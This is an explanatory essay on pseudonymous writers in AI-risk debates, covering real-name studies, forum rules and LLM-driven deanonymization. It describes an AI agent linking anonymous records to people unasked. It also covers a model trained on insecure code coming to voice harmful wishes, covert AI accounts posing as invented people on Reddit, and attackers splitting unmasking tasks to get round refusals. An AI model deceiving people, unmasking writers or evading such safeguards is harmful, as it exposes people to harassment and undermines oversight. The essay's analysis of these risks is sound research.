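Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) argue in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* that people are often proud of being aggressive in political disputes. Real-name policies are based on the assumption that they are ashamed of it. Someone who believes a minister is corrupt sees an angry comment as a public service, and signing it makes it more persuasive and earns the approval of like-minded people.

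Rost and colleagues tested this on 532,197 comments from a German petition website. Everyone who signed a petition gave the organisers a name and address but could hide the name from other readers, and 29 per cent of commenters did. The researchers counted aggressive expressions using a list of 1,481 words. Commenters who showed their names used slightly more of these expressions, and the gap was widest on controversial petitions and those connected with a scandal.

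The difference was tiny, about two aggressive expressions per hundred comments. People chose whether to show their names, so we can't infer from the study what would happen if a site forced everyone to do so. Perhaps the most committed campaigners were angrier and more willing to be named. The word list also caught some strong criticism that wasn't abuse. For example, one comment that Rost and colleagues present as among the most aggressive condemned a politician's theories as racist and degrading, which is harsh but directed at the theories.

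Civil Beat, a Hawaiian news site, published an essay attacking the use of this study as evidence for pseudonyms, on the grounds that petitions aren't news articles and that the researchers disclaimed any conclusion about cause and effect. Both points are fair. A petition page also attracts mostly people who agree with each other, so a named commenter has little reason to expect a hostile reply.

Still, the half a million comments show that plenty of people will be aggressive under their own names. The Coral Project's *The Real Name Fallacy* cites a 2014 survey in which about half of American adults who had suffered online harassment knew who their attacker was. A real-name rule would do little for them. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies* argues that real names can also help to drive misinformation when people strongly dislike the other political side.

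### What improves and what is lost

The studies' results look more consistent when grouped by outcome. The table also includes a case from *Online Deliberation Design* (2013), a review of research on online discussion, in which a company stopped letting employees post anonymously on its internal forum.

| Change | Civility | Reasoning | Volume | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffington Post, throwaway accounts to durable pseudonyms | Improved | Complexity rose | Fell sharply | Worst offenders, among others |
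| Huffington Post, durable pseudonyms to Facebook names | Not measured | Complexity fell | Stayed far below 2013 | Not known |
| South Korea, identity checks with names hidden | Little or no lasting gain | Not measured | Dipped, then rose | Not known |
| TechCrunch, mixed system to Facebook names | Slightly better | Shorter, less relevant comments | Fewer per article | Not known |
| Company forum, anonymous to named | Not reported | Shorter, narrower posts | Fell | Not known |

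The evidence best supports making it harder for users to replace their names. Showing real names seems to reduce swearing a little, but there is no good evidence that it improves people's reasoning, and there are a few signs that they say less. In South Korea, verifying users' identities without showing them publicly did little for civility and created a serious risk that the identity data would be stolen.

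The last column is the weakest part of this research. Even at the Huffington Post, where the researchers could see that the worst offenders had left, they could not ask other commenters why they had stopped commenting. Some may have left because they feared their employers, and others because they didn't want to bother registering.

Experiments could fill some of these gaps because the researcher decides who is anonymous. In one online discussion among Korean voters before an election, people participated more when they could post anonymously, but outside observers rated the discussion more highly when participants gave some clue to their identity, which did not have to be a name. Moore and colleagues point out that a description such as "38-year-old mother of two" may tell readers more than a name would. An AI forum could similarly ask pseudonymous members to say whether they work for an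 AI company, although in a small field even that might help someone identify them.

A team that included researchers from the National University of Singapore built a social media platform to study arguments about gun control, according to NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences' *Behind Anonymity* (2022). The team treated hiding a person's identity and hiding their social group as separate kinds of anonymity, and measured how constructive, well justified and uncivil the discussion was. A similar experiment on AI risk could vary names while keeping the moderators and the news the same.

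### From news comments to arguments about AI

Most of these comments were quick reactions to the day's news by people who would never meet. Arguments about AI risk on LessWrong or the EA Forum are longer, and many of the participants know each other. These forums have moderators and regular members with reputations to protect, so they probably already have most of the benefit the Huffington Post gained in December 2013 by making names harder to replace. X has more to gain from such a change, because a persistent harasser there can open another account.

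Real-name rules could also cause a different kind of loss on an AI forum than on a news site. When a news site loses a thousand trolls, its average comment improves and readers are better off. If an AI forum adopted real names and lost one employee who knew that a model had failed a safety test, its average post might also become more polite and more complex, but none of the measures in these studies would detect the missing warning. A drop in comments that is harmless under a celebrity story could do serious harm in a debate where a few people hold most of the important facts.

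Abuse also drives people away. Civil Beat's essay argues that fear of anonymous attacks makes others stop commenting, which leaves trolls to dominate the discussion. Cho and Kwon review some research that supports this, finding that people who see more uncivil comments become more reluctant to join in. An AI ethics researcher who gets a stream of insults from new accounts might speak more freely on a site that made such accounts hard to open, which the site could do without publishing anyone's legal name.

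Professional communities are a closer comparison than news sites, though the evidence from them is sparse. Omernick and Sood describe a 2005 study by Kilner and Hoadley of a website where military professionals learned from one another. Banning anonymous posts almost eliminated negative comments, and a later ban on pseudonyms had no noticeable further effect. This fits the pattern at the Huffington Post. But negative comments on such a site might include justified complaints about commanders as well as pointless insults, and losing both doesn't necessarily make a forum healthier. The company forum in the table illustrates this risk, since employees who had to give their names wrote less and kept to narrower subjects.

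The effect of a new audience may also be stronger in AI than it was on Facebook. A Huffington Post reader who argued about tax in front of relatives risked family tension, but a junior AI researcher may risk a job or a grant. If the researcher writes something safer as a result, as Penney's theory predicts, it may still score well on a count of words like "because" and "perhaps".

Question-and-answer sites could provide a better test of accuracy, because readers can often check whether an answer is right, which they can't do with a forecast about AI. Guo and Caine (2021) identify a site's policy on names as one factor that may be related to answer quality, user engagement and the amount of trolling. Comparing sites can't isolate the policy's effect, because a site that asks for real names also attracts different people.

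The studies also predate language models that can write fluent comments in bulk. A troll can now produce hundreds of courteous, well-organised posts under as many names, and software that counts causal and tentative words would score them highly. Word counts are therefore a poorer guide to reasoning than they were in 2014. The ease of producing such posts also strengthens the case for limiting how many names one person can have. The Huffington Post did this without revealing commenters' identities to readers.

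## Pseudonymous writers in the debate on AI risk

Unlike most people who comment on news sites, a few pseudonymous writers in the AI debate have built reputations worth protecting, and researchers at universities and AI companies now cite them in technical papers. Other people use pseudonyms to campaign, to talk about the company they work for, or to accuse someone in their own community. Readers can check some of these claims without knowing who made them, but for others the writer's identity matters a great deal.

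### Essayists and researchers

Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is a pseudonymous researcher who publishes long essays on his website. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation with a podcaster, he said the biggest benefit of being unknown was that people who can't place a writer have to read a little of his work before dismissing him. He also mentioned past attacks on himself or his family, and was glad that strangers could not mail heroin to his home or send armed police there.

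The clearest technical contribution under a pseudonym is the "logit lens", which a writer called nostalgebraist described on LessWrong in 2020. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, processes text in a stack of layers. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next word. nostalgebraist applied the same calculation to the earlier layers, which the model itself never does, to get a prediction from each one. The predictions made sense, and looked like a rough guess that the model refines from layer to layer.

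The post, *interpreting GPT*, came with a notebook of code that let anyone repeat the experiment. In 2021 nostalgebraist added a second notebook applying the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Other researchers then found a serious weakness in the method. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available models, and that it showed nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the largest GPT-Neo model. A model may represent the same thing differently at different layers, so a calculation designed for the last layer can misread the earlier ones. The paper's "tuned lens" adds a trained correction for each layer and produced readable predictions at much earlier layers.

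Researchers didn't need nostalgebraist's legal name to find the method useful or to discover where it fails. *Week 1* of a Northeastern University course on how language models work lists the post as required reading. The Bau Lab, a research group there, credits the method in its teaching text to "an anonymous blog post". This is slightly wrong, because nostalgebraist is a lasting pseudonym that scholars cite as they would a surname.

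Pseudonymous writers have also influenced how an AI company thinks about its products. In September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a writer called janus published the essay "Simulators". *Janus' Simulators*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog, explains that AI safety theorists had spent the 2010s arguing over which of several kinds of AI would be safest, including an "oracle" that only answers questions. janus argued that language models were none of these kinds and were closer to simulators, which can produce many characters without being any of them. Some readers thought the essay's concrete claims did not hold up, while others thought it had captured something important that nobody else had put into words.

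In *the void* (June 2025), nostalgebraist took up a related theme, arguing that developers had asked models to play an assistant but had barely described its character. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that he agreed with nearly all of it, but not with the idea that writing about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. His colleague Sam Marks also replied.

Eight months later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a similar theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They did not claim the idea was original, and they credited janus and nostalgebraist along with several people who write under their own names. In their version, a language model first learns to imitate all sorts of people and characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

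The theory predicts, for example, that a model trained to slip security holes into code will become more like the kind of person who would do that. Researchers found that such models do start expressing a wish to harm humans, and that this doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues are still unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

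These success stories show that experts can take a pseudonymous writer seriously, but not how often they do, because nobody keeps a list of good pseudonymous essays that readers ignored.

### Company staff, campaigners and burner accounts

Some employees of AI companies post under pseudonyms. In *Read the Roon* (2024), the blogger thezvi described the OpenAI employee roon as one of the few worthy opponents in arguments about AI risk, someone who wants AI development to go ahead but engages with the actual questions. Readers know that roon works for OpenAI, so they can take that into account when they read the posts.

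Campaigners such as "Beff Jezos" have used pseudonyms to promote a cause, partly through jokes. Jokes can spread far beyond the people who made them. Marks and colleagues illustrate their paper with the "masked shoggoth", an internet meme of a monster in a friendly mask. It represents the worry that a language model has aims of its own and only plays the part of a helpful assistant. Readers can judge whether that worry is reasonable without knowing who first drew the monster.

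Throwaway accounts on the EA Forum are usually called burner accounts, and early in 2023 people used them for a wave of complaints about effective altruism. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* was written by someone who claimed to work for an organisation that depended on Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the complaints were not about AI, but the funder is also important to AI safety researchers. According to Transformer, it has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

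This author feared that asking the funder about a grant would put them on a blacklist and cost their organisation its funding. They hoped that no such list existed, but thought that even a 1 to 20 per cent chance was too high for someone who had to earn a living, which is almost exactly the calculation that deterrence theory describes.

### What readers can check without a name

*The Ethics of Posting*, an EA Forum post by another pseudonymous author, argues that readers can judge an abstract argument without knowing anything about the speaker. Its example is a proof posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, during a discussion of an anime series. Fans wanted to know how many episodes they would have to watch to see a series in every possible order, if the orders could overlap. For three episodes the answer is nine, because the sequence 123121321 contains all six orders. An anonymous user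 proved that for n episodes the number is at least

**n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3**

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Mathematicians checked the proof and published it with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as an author. If the user had turned out to be a famous professor or a bored teenager, the proof would have been no more or less correct.

Code is almost as easy to judge. Anyone who suspected that nostalgebraist had picked flattering examples could run the notebook on different text.

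In 2020 Branwen argued in an essay that AI would keep improving as developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power. He had treated GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger new model, as the crucial test, since it should have been unimpressive if the idea was wrong. It impressed him, but he found people on Twitter dismissing it because it hadn't beaten the best existing systems. Developers have since built far larger and more capable models, which supports his forecast over the dismissals. Branwen credits Shane Legg, who had predicted on his own blog that the first general-purpose AI system would arrive around 2019. Readers can check Branwen's forecast against later events just as they can check Legg's, although only Legg used his legal name.

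However, a pseudonymous forecaster can cheat. Someone could open eight accounts, give a different set of answers to three yes-or-no questions from each, and delete the seven that got something wrong. The remaining account would have a perfect record. A long record under one name is much harder to fake this way, because the number of accounts needed doubles with every question.

A writer's name matters more when the writer claims expertise. If a professional statistician calls an analysis nonsense, readers have reason to take notice, and they may also trust a pseudonymous writer who has done good statistical work for years. They have no reason to believe someone with a new account who claims to be a professional statistician. That person would do better to point out the mistake, because readers can check a calculation no matter who did it.

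Inside testimony is harder still, as *Why People Use Burner Accounts* illustrates. The author made three kinds of claim:

- **A public fact.** Open Philanthropy had given a fellowship programme $1.8 million in December 2022, during a pause in "most" of its new grants for work on humanity's long-term future. Readers could check this without trusting the author, but the word "most" allowed for exceptions, so the grant was weak evidence of favouritism.
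- **A specific event.** The author believed that the funder had rescued a conference from debt after it took place in August 2022. The lead organiser replied under his own name that funders had approved three grants in February and July, and that the conference had never been in debt. A colleague who had helped to run it agreed, and the author withdrew the claim.
- **A hidden practice.** The author said that some groups kept blacklists. Nobody could settle this. The author didn't dare to ask the groups, and readers couldn't tell whether the author had seen such a list or only heard rumours.

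The organisers had an interest in defending themselves, but they gave dates that the funder could have contradicted. They also risked their reputations if they were lying, whereas the burner account had no reputation to lose. If the author had signed the post, colleagues could at least have judged what someone in that job was likely to know about blacklists.

Independence from financial interests is perhaps the hardest thing to check. Readers could not have told from the wording of Beff Jezos's posts that Verdon ran an AI hardware company. Branwen has told his readers that he received six figures in donations in the years after the Patel interview, but they depend on him for that information. Writers who use their own names can hide their income too, but a journalist who knows a writer's name has somewhere to start looking.

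### Whether pseudonyms make the debate better

Many defenders of pseudonyms hope readers will judge ideas on their merits. The Journal of Controversial Ideas, a peer-reviewed journal that covers many subjects, lets authors use a pseudonym because some might otherwise be too afraid to publish. One of its editors, the philosopher Jeff McMahan, said that "the ideas and arguments stand on their own", according to Times Higher Education's *Should academics be allowed to publish anonymously*. Pseudonyms don't seem to have made it easy to publish in the journal. The editors had rejected 68 of its first 91 submissions and accepted 10, with the rest still under review.

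Critics reply that authors should answer for what they publish. *The Journal of Controversial Ideas*, an article in The Conversation, describes how three American academics got seven hoax papers into humanities journals under pseudonyms or borrowed identities. A rule requiring real names might have deterred them. But the journals' reviewers also failed to notice that the papers were bad, and knowing who wrote them might not have helped the reviewers do so.

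AI safety researchers give unusual weight to what people write. According to Transformer, people join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, by earning existing members' trust, mostly through good posts, and a job in AI alignment isn't enough. This suits pseudonymous writers, who can't mention their jobs. But readers also consider a writer's reputation. By 2025 many of them knew nostalgebraist for the logit lens, and they probably gave *the void* more attention than they would have given the same essay from a stranger. A durable pseudonym removes prejudices about a writer's age, sex or employer, but it creates a new kind of status, earned through writing.

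Pseudonyms can also help junior researchers share unfinished ideas. Transformer reports that, around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish and post online. A junior researcher there may find it easier to post under a pseudonym than to go through a review by lawyers and publicists, provided the idea doesn't draw on confidential work.

The case against pseudonyms is strongest when a new account attacks a named person. *The Ethics of Posting* calls this unfair because only the accused risks their reputation. It advises people who are afraid to accuse someone openly to go to a trusted third party, who can act for them or vouch for the claim.

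One commenter answered with a hypothetical case. An employee knows that a prominent person has behaved badly but fears retaliation. Two other people have each seen something odd and dismissed it. If the employee posts an anonymous accusation, the other two may realise that their observations fit, and a respected outsider may then investigate. The accusation is meant to get the others talking, so it doesn't have to be convincing on its own.

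When the author asked for a real example, another commenter described anonymous posts that had led a community to expel someone. The author replied that insiders had known who wrote the posts, and doubted that the posts would have worked otherwise. If that is right, the example supports hiding accusers' identities from the public but not from everyone. The author also said that private reports to trusted people had a much better record than burner accounts, but such reports leave little public evidence, so readers have to take this on trust. A third commenter objected to the demand for courage because the accuser would bear all the harm from speaking while everyone shared the benefit.

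Sock puppets make accusations harder to weigh. *The Ethics of Posting* suggests that a few people may have been behind a large share of the recent burner accounts, but gives no count. Outsiders had no way to find out, as with the accounts that attacked Gebru.

Burner accounts may even spread the fear that leads people to use them. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, another EA Forum post from early 2023, took their popularity as a sign that the community was failing at something. One commenter suspected a cascade in which people heard that critics had suffered for speaking openly, so they criticised anonymously, and the number of anonymous critics convinced others that open criticism was dangerous. If so, the number of burner accounts is a poor measure of the real danger, though it may still reflect how afraid people feel.

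Pseudonyms are also of little use in formal settings such as legislative hearings, where witnesses give their names and members can ask what they know and who pays them. Someone else can present a pseudonymous writer's argument, and Marks could explain janus's ideas to a committee as well as janus could. But if a named person passes on a pseudonymous employee's account of a failed safety test, the committee can't question the employee.

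### Forum rules and private checks

Forums have tried to stop the abuses without banning pseudonyms. The EA Forum encourages real names but lets people use pseudonyms and hold several accounts, according to Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum*. Users may not impersonate another person, vote twice on the same post, or use several accounts to express the same opinion. A ban applies to the person, so it also covers any new account they open. Users also may not reveal the real name of anyone who is anonymous on the forum or elsewhere online.

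To enforce this, moderators can look at the IP addresses behind posts and at voting records, but only if they strongly suspect sock puppets, mass downvoting or an attempt to evade a ban, or have a severe safety concern. They promise never to share the addresses, but they reserve the right to explain a ban publicly, even if the explanation hints at who someone is. A pseudonymous user therefore has to trust the moderators' judgement as well as their security.

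In comments on *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, a moderator said the team would start replying to anonymous accusations made without evidence, to remind readers that anyone could have written them. One user disliked the idea of suppressing rumours, saying that many true stories can't be verified and that more rumours might have helped before the scandal at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. A warning seems a reasonable compromise, since it leaves the accusation up for others to confirm.

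These checks can show that two accounts are connected, but not that an account belongs to an engineer at an AI company. Somebody has to know the writer to confirm that. Patel interviewed Branwen in person and had a friend, Chris Painter, voice his words for the published episode to keep him anonymous. Listeners therefore rely on Patel's word that Branwen is a real person who gave those answers.

The Journal of Controversial Ideas similarly lets academics who publish under a pseudonym claim a paper later or reveal their authorship only to selected people. A junior researcher can therefore get credit for the paper on a job application without the public finding out. An editor or moderator could go further by checking a writer's job and shareholdings, then confirming to readers, without naming the writer, that the writer works in the field and owns no stake in a rival company.

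The drawback is that someone else now knows the author's identity, which hackers or a subpoena could expose. The Journal of Controversial Ideas advises authors to avoid an email address that their employer can read, and suggests software that hides their location. Authors must also agree not to hold the journal legally responsible if their identity gets out, which looks like a sensible warning after the OpenReview leak.

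### Accounts with nobody behind them

Readers can no longer assume that a pseudonymous post comes from a person. In April 2025, moderators of Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for months without users' consent. The accounts had posted more than a thousand comments, some in the voice of invented people, such as a trauma counsellor. The forum isn't about AI risk, but the method would work just as well for inventing an employee worried about an AI company. Such fake testimony does the most harm to real employees, who cannot prove that they are real.

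In the AI debate, the evidence is mostly about AI-written text. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* reports that a growing number of posts and comments seem to be written wholly or partly by language models. This doesn't show how many accounts are fake, because real people can post text that a model wrote.

People are also unreliable at telling humans from AI. When Patel released his interview with Branwen, a fair number of viewers mistook Painter's voice for an AI's and complained that it was robotic and unconvincing.

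LessWrong now forbids first-time writers from using any AI-written text in their submissions but gives established users more freedom. This resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick predicted, a disadvantage newcomers face because of the damage done by easily created identities. The rule will burden someone with a single important warning, and perhaps poor English, more than it burdens a regular. A moderator commenting under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* explained that people who post something implicitly vouch that it is worth reading, whether or not they agree with it, and that a model's output comes with no such promise.

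The EA Forum allows bots if they have "(bot)" in their names, but a dishonest operator will leave the label off. In July 2026 its moderators decided to use detection software to label AI-written posts automatically, because voluntary disclosure had worked badly. Some users had disclosed trivial help, while others said they had heavily edited text that a model had largely written.

Some researchers have proposed a more general solution called "personhood credentials", a modern version of Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable pseudonym. A trusted body, such as a government office, would issue one to each real person, and websites could use it to limit each person to one account without learning their name. This would make it much harder to run many sock puppets or invented people. It would not stop someone from lending their credential to a bot or posting a model's words as their own. It also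 would not show that someone accusing a company had ever worked there.

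## How language models unmask pseudonymous writers

Pseudonymous writers have always left clues to who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) cites older research showing that a postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. A writer who mentions an employer, a city and a conference talk may reveal just as much, especially in a small field. If each clue halves the number of possible authors, 14 clues are enough to identify one person among 10,000.

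Most pseudonymous writers were safe because identifying them took so much work that few people would do it to unmask a minor critic. Somebody had to read hundreds of posts and find a person who fitted all the clues, which could take hours. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that unmasking people usually took specialist knowledge, purpose-built software and checking by hand.

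In 2023 the blogger Jeff Kaufman wrote software that compared writing styles on LessWrong and the EA Forum. *Linking Alt Accounts* (jefftk, 2023) reports that the software consistently linked accounts, including at least one secret second account he already knew about. He published neither the code nor the matches. Language models have since made this kind of work much easier.

### Unmasking for a few dollars

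Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, a language model that can search the web by itself, could identify users of the technology forum Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each user had revealed. The agent could either name someone or decline to guess.

The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users (67 per cent). It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did worse on Reddit users who discussed software careers, identifying 9 of 36, probably because many of them wrote about their work only in general terms.

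In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they used AI, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and matched six of them to particular publications. Some were theses, which have only one author, so the match pointed to a single person. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

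Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of the names correct. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that survived checking, or 3.4 per cent, so most participants stayed anonymous. Scientists who described a distinctive project were most at risk of being identified. Neither team had a list of the real participants, so both had to judge by hand how well each interview fitted the person or publication.

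Exposure could have hurt them, since Li notes that some had criticised colleagues, admitted to lacking technical confidence or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. The script for the general workforce interviews had included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication and that it had told them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Researchers who interview AI company staff about self-censorship would be wise to keep the transcripts private.

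An attacker can also start with a known person and look for their pseudonymous account. An employer could do this for its entire staff. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Broadly, language models picked out what each account revealed about its owner, compared this with the profiles, and estimated how likely each match was. When the researchers set the system so that 99 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 per cent.

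People who write more are easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in a large Reddit film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had discussed one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more.

### Why careful writers are harder to find

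The Hacker News users in these tests had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The links were later removed for the tests, but these users had not been trying to hide their identities. People who fear exposure probably mention fewer employers and projects, so recall is likely to be lower for them.

Lermen and colleagues expect wrong guesses to be no more common outside their tests. But the share of matches that are correct also depends on how many of the accounts an attacker investigates belong to someone on the attacker's list of candidates. Suppose a company compares every critical account on a forum with its staff list. Most of the critics may never have worked there, and the system could wrongly match any of them to an innocent employee.

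Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula:

**precision = m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)**

Here m is the share of targets who have a match. Of those targets, r is the share the system identifies correctly and w is the share for whom it names the wrong person. Of the targets without a match, f is the share for whom it names somebody.

The table shows the results when a system with r at 45 per cent, w at 0.5 per cent and f at 1 per cent investigates 100,000 accounts. These rates are invented, but they give about 99 per cent precision when everyone has a match.

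| Accounts with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |

An attacker who accepts only the surest matches will be right more often but will find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves, then tried to match 10,000 earlier halves to later ones, when only 5,000 had a match. From the results they calculated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could find 9 per cent of those who did, and 90 per cent of the matches the attacker accepted would be correct.

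That calculation is unreliable. To reach 90 per cent precision under those conditions, the system could name someone for no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match, and a test with 5,000 such accounts is far too small to measure an error that rare.

### Weighing a single match

The starting odds matter just as much when someone investigates one person. Before Forbes named Guillaume Verdon as the owner of the "Beff Jezos" account, an expert compared recordings of the two voices. Baker-White reported that the speaker was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Taken literally, this means he was almost certainly the speaker.

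But a voice comparison can't establish that by itself. It can show how much more likely such a close match would be if Verdon was speaking than if someone else was, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If the expert's figure was a likelihood ratio, an investigator has to multiply it by the odds, before the voice comparison, that Verdon was Jezos.

Suppose Forbes had known nothing about Jezos and had picked Verdon from 10 million other possible speakers:

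**1/10,000,000 × 2,954,870 ≈ 0.295**

Odds of 0.295 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 23 per cent, so Verdon would probably have been the wrong man, despite a likelihood ratio of nearly three million.

In fact, Forbes had first matched details that Jezos revealed about himself to public facts about Verdon. If those details had already brought the odds to 1 to 1,000, the calculation would be:

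**1/1,000 × 2,954,870 ≈ 2,955**

Odds of 2,955 to 1 correspond to a probability of more than 99.9 per cent. Verdon then confirmed that he ran the account.

The multiplication works only if the voice adds new information. If the biographical details had already narrowed the search to people from one region, including a regional accent would count the region twice. Similarly, a writing habit that is rare on the internet as a whole may be common among LessWrong regulars, in which case it does little to identify which of them wrote a post.

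### Naming a writer from one text

By April 2026 some writers had found that a language model could name them from a single passage without searching the web. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished drafts. The model named her from 125 words of a political column, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Other companies' models sometimes guessed wrong, and one attributed the column to Scott Alexander.

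Other writers had similar results. *Will AI end anonymity?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom the same model identified from passages of 124 to 1,441 words. Kaufman had needed custom software three years before, but now he needed only a short question. *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026) reports that models from three companies recognised three short pieces of his recent writing, but none recognised his college application drafts from 2003.

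These are all prolific writers testing their own work. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran a much larger test on about 15,000 anonymous reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. The technology reporter 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, adds that the worst of the five models tested scored 5.4 per cent, and that Fable 5.2 did equally well on 398 private reviews from other conferences. Anyone who obtains an unsigned review can now try to identify its author without a leak like OpenReview's.

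Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92 per cent of stories by people it rated as very familiar, but none of the 91 stories by unknown authors.

A model working from style alone can link a text only to a name it has seen attached to similar writing. If someone has only ever written under one pseudonym, the model may therefore identify only the pseudonym. Piper found that the models couldn't identify friends who had published little under their real names. A well-known AI researcher who opens a throwaway account is at much more risk, because their papers and blog posts are available for comparison. An AI company employee who has published nothing is safer from this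 method, but could still reveal their identity by describing their job.

Being little known may not protect pseudonymous writers for long. Fable 5.2 identified 8 per cent of the Reddit users it rated only a little familiar, and 38 per cent when Desai and colleagues let it reason for longer.

### When the model names the wrong person

Desai and colleagues asked the model for a best guess even when it was unsure, so it presumably put someone else's name to many of the reviews it failed to attribute correctly. Across their tests, Fable 5.2 was right 87 per cent of the time when it gave its answer a confidence of at least 25 per cent.

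When a model guesses wrong, it may name someone close to the real author. When Piper tested a friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude guessed two of the friend's close friends, one of them Piper. It attributed another friend's writing to a different friend. If an AI company tried to find an internal critic this way, it might blame a colleague who shared the critic's opinions and phrasing. Someone could also imitate a rival's style to get the rival blamed.

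People wrongly identified can suffer the same harassment as the real author, and have no easy way to prove that they didn't write something. An employer who rejects a job applicant because of a supposed match may never mention it, leaving the applicant no chance to deny it. Wen and Li warn that a defence which misleads an attacker into naming an unrelated person "shifts the harm rather than removing it".

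### Defences and their costs

Wen and Li tested several defences on invented interviews based on real people who had revealed their identities on Reddit. The table gives average results for 12 versions of AI models on 143 interviews. For each interview, at least one version had identified the subject before any defence was applied, so the starting rate is unusually high.

| Defence | Subjects identified | Main cost |
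|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | None |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 62% | Some loss of detail |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | 46% | The speaker's own words |
| Cutting phrases a model judged identifying | 35% | Possibly important details |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34% | Accuracy |
| Telling the attacker's model to protect privacy | 22% | An attacker can leave this out |

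Masking names, the standard precaution, made little difference. At least one model still identified 85 per cent of the subjects, because an ordinary description of someone's role, project and dates can be enough to identify them. Including false details worked better, and no model identified the subject in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected the contradictions but classified them as transcription errors.

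A writer making a general argument can change details, such as the city where a conversation took place, without misleading anyone. This works badly for a whistleblower, because an employee who changes the date of a failed safety test or the name of the model involved makes the warning harder to check and gives the company an easy way to discredit it.

Kaufman recommends having a language model rewrite anything posted from a secret account. In 2026 he suggested asking for Piper's style, joking that if everyone did so she could plausibly deny her own anonymous writing. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting helps only partly. It can disguise a writer's style, but it leaves in any facts they reveal about themselves. A critic who asks a company's own chatbot to disguise a complaint about that company also sends the company the complaint.

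Rewriting a post with a model also creates a problem because LessWrong bans AI-written text in first posts and the EA Forum automatically labels it. In one of Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 recognised AI-written prose in 81 per cent of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the words. A newcomer who wants to warn people about an AI company may therefore have to choose between writing in a recognisable style and submitting a post that moderators reject or readers distrust.

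Deleting old posts helps little, because existing models have already learned from them. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites make it harder to copy posts in bulk, but this would also hinder researchers who study how people argue online.

AI companies could train their models to refuse to identify people, but Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse now. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals would work, because an attacker can divide the job into harmless-looking tasks such as summarising and searching. Ko and colleagues found that an agent sometimes linked anonymous records to a person without being asked. Privacy instructions reduced this but made the agent worse at its assigned task.

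Instructions can also stop a model from naming a person without stopping it from identifying them. In Wen and Li's test, the models had already found the subject's name in 37 per cent of the cases where they withheld it. More than half of the answers that withheld a name still described the person in detail. Attackers can run openly available models on their own computers, where no company's safeguards apply. Three such models identified the subject in between 15 and 28 per cent of all the invented interviews without searching the web.

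### Whether writers have reacted

If deterrence theory is right, some pseudonymous writers should already be posting less or disguising their style, but none of these studies measured whether they are. The experiments show what a hostile reader could do, but not how many such readers have tried it or how many writers know about the danger.

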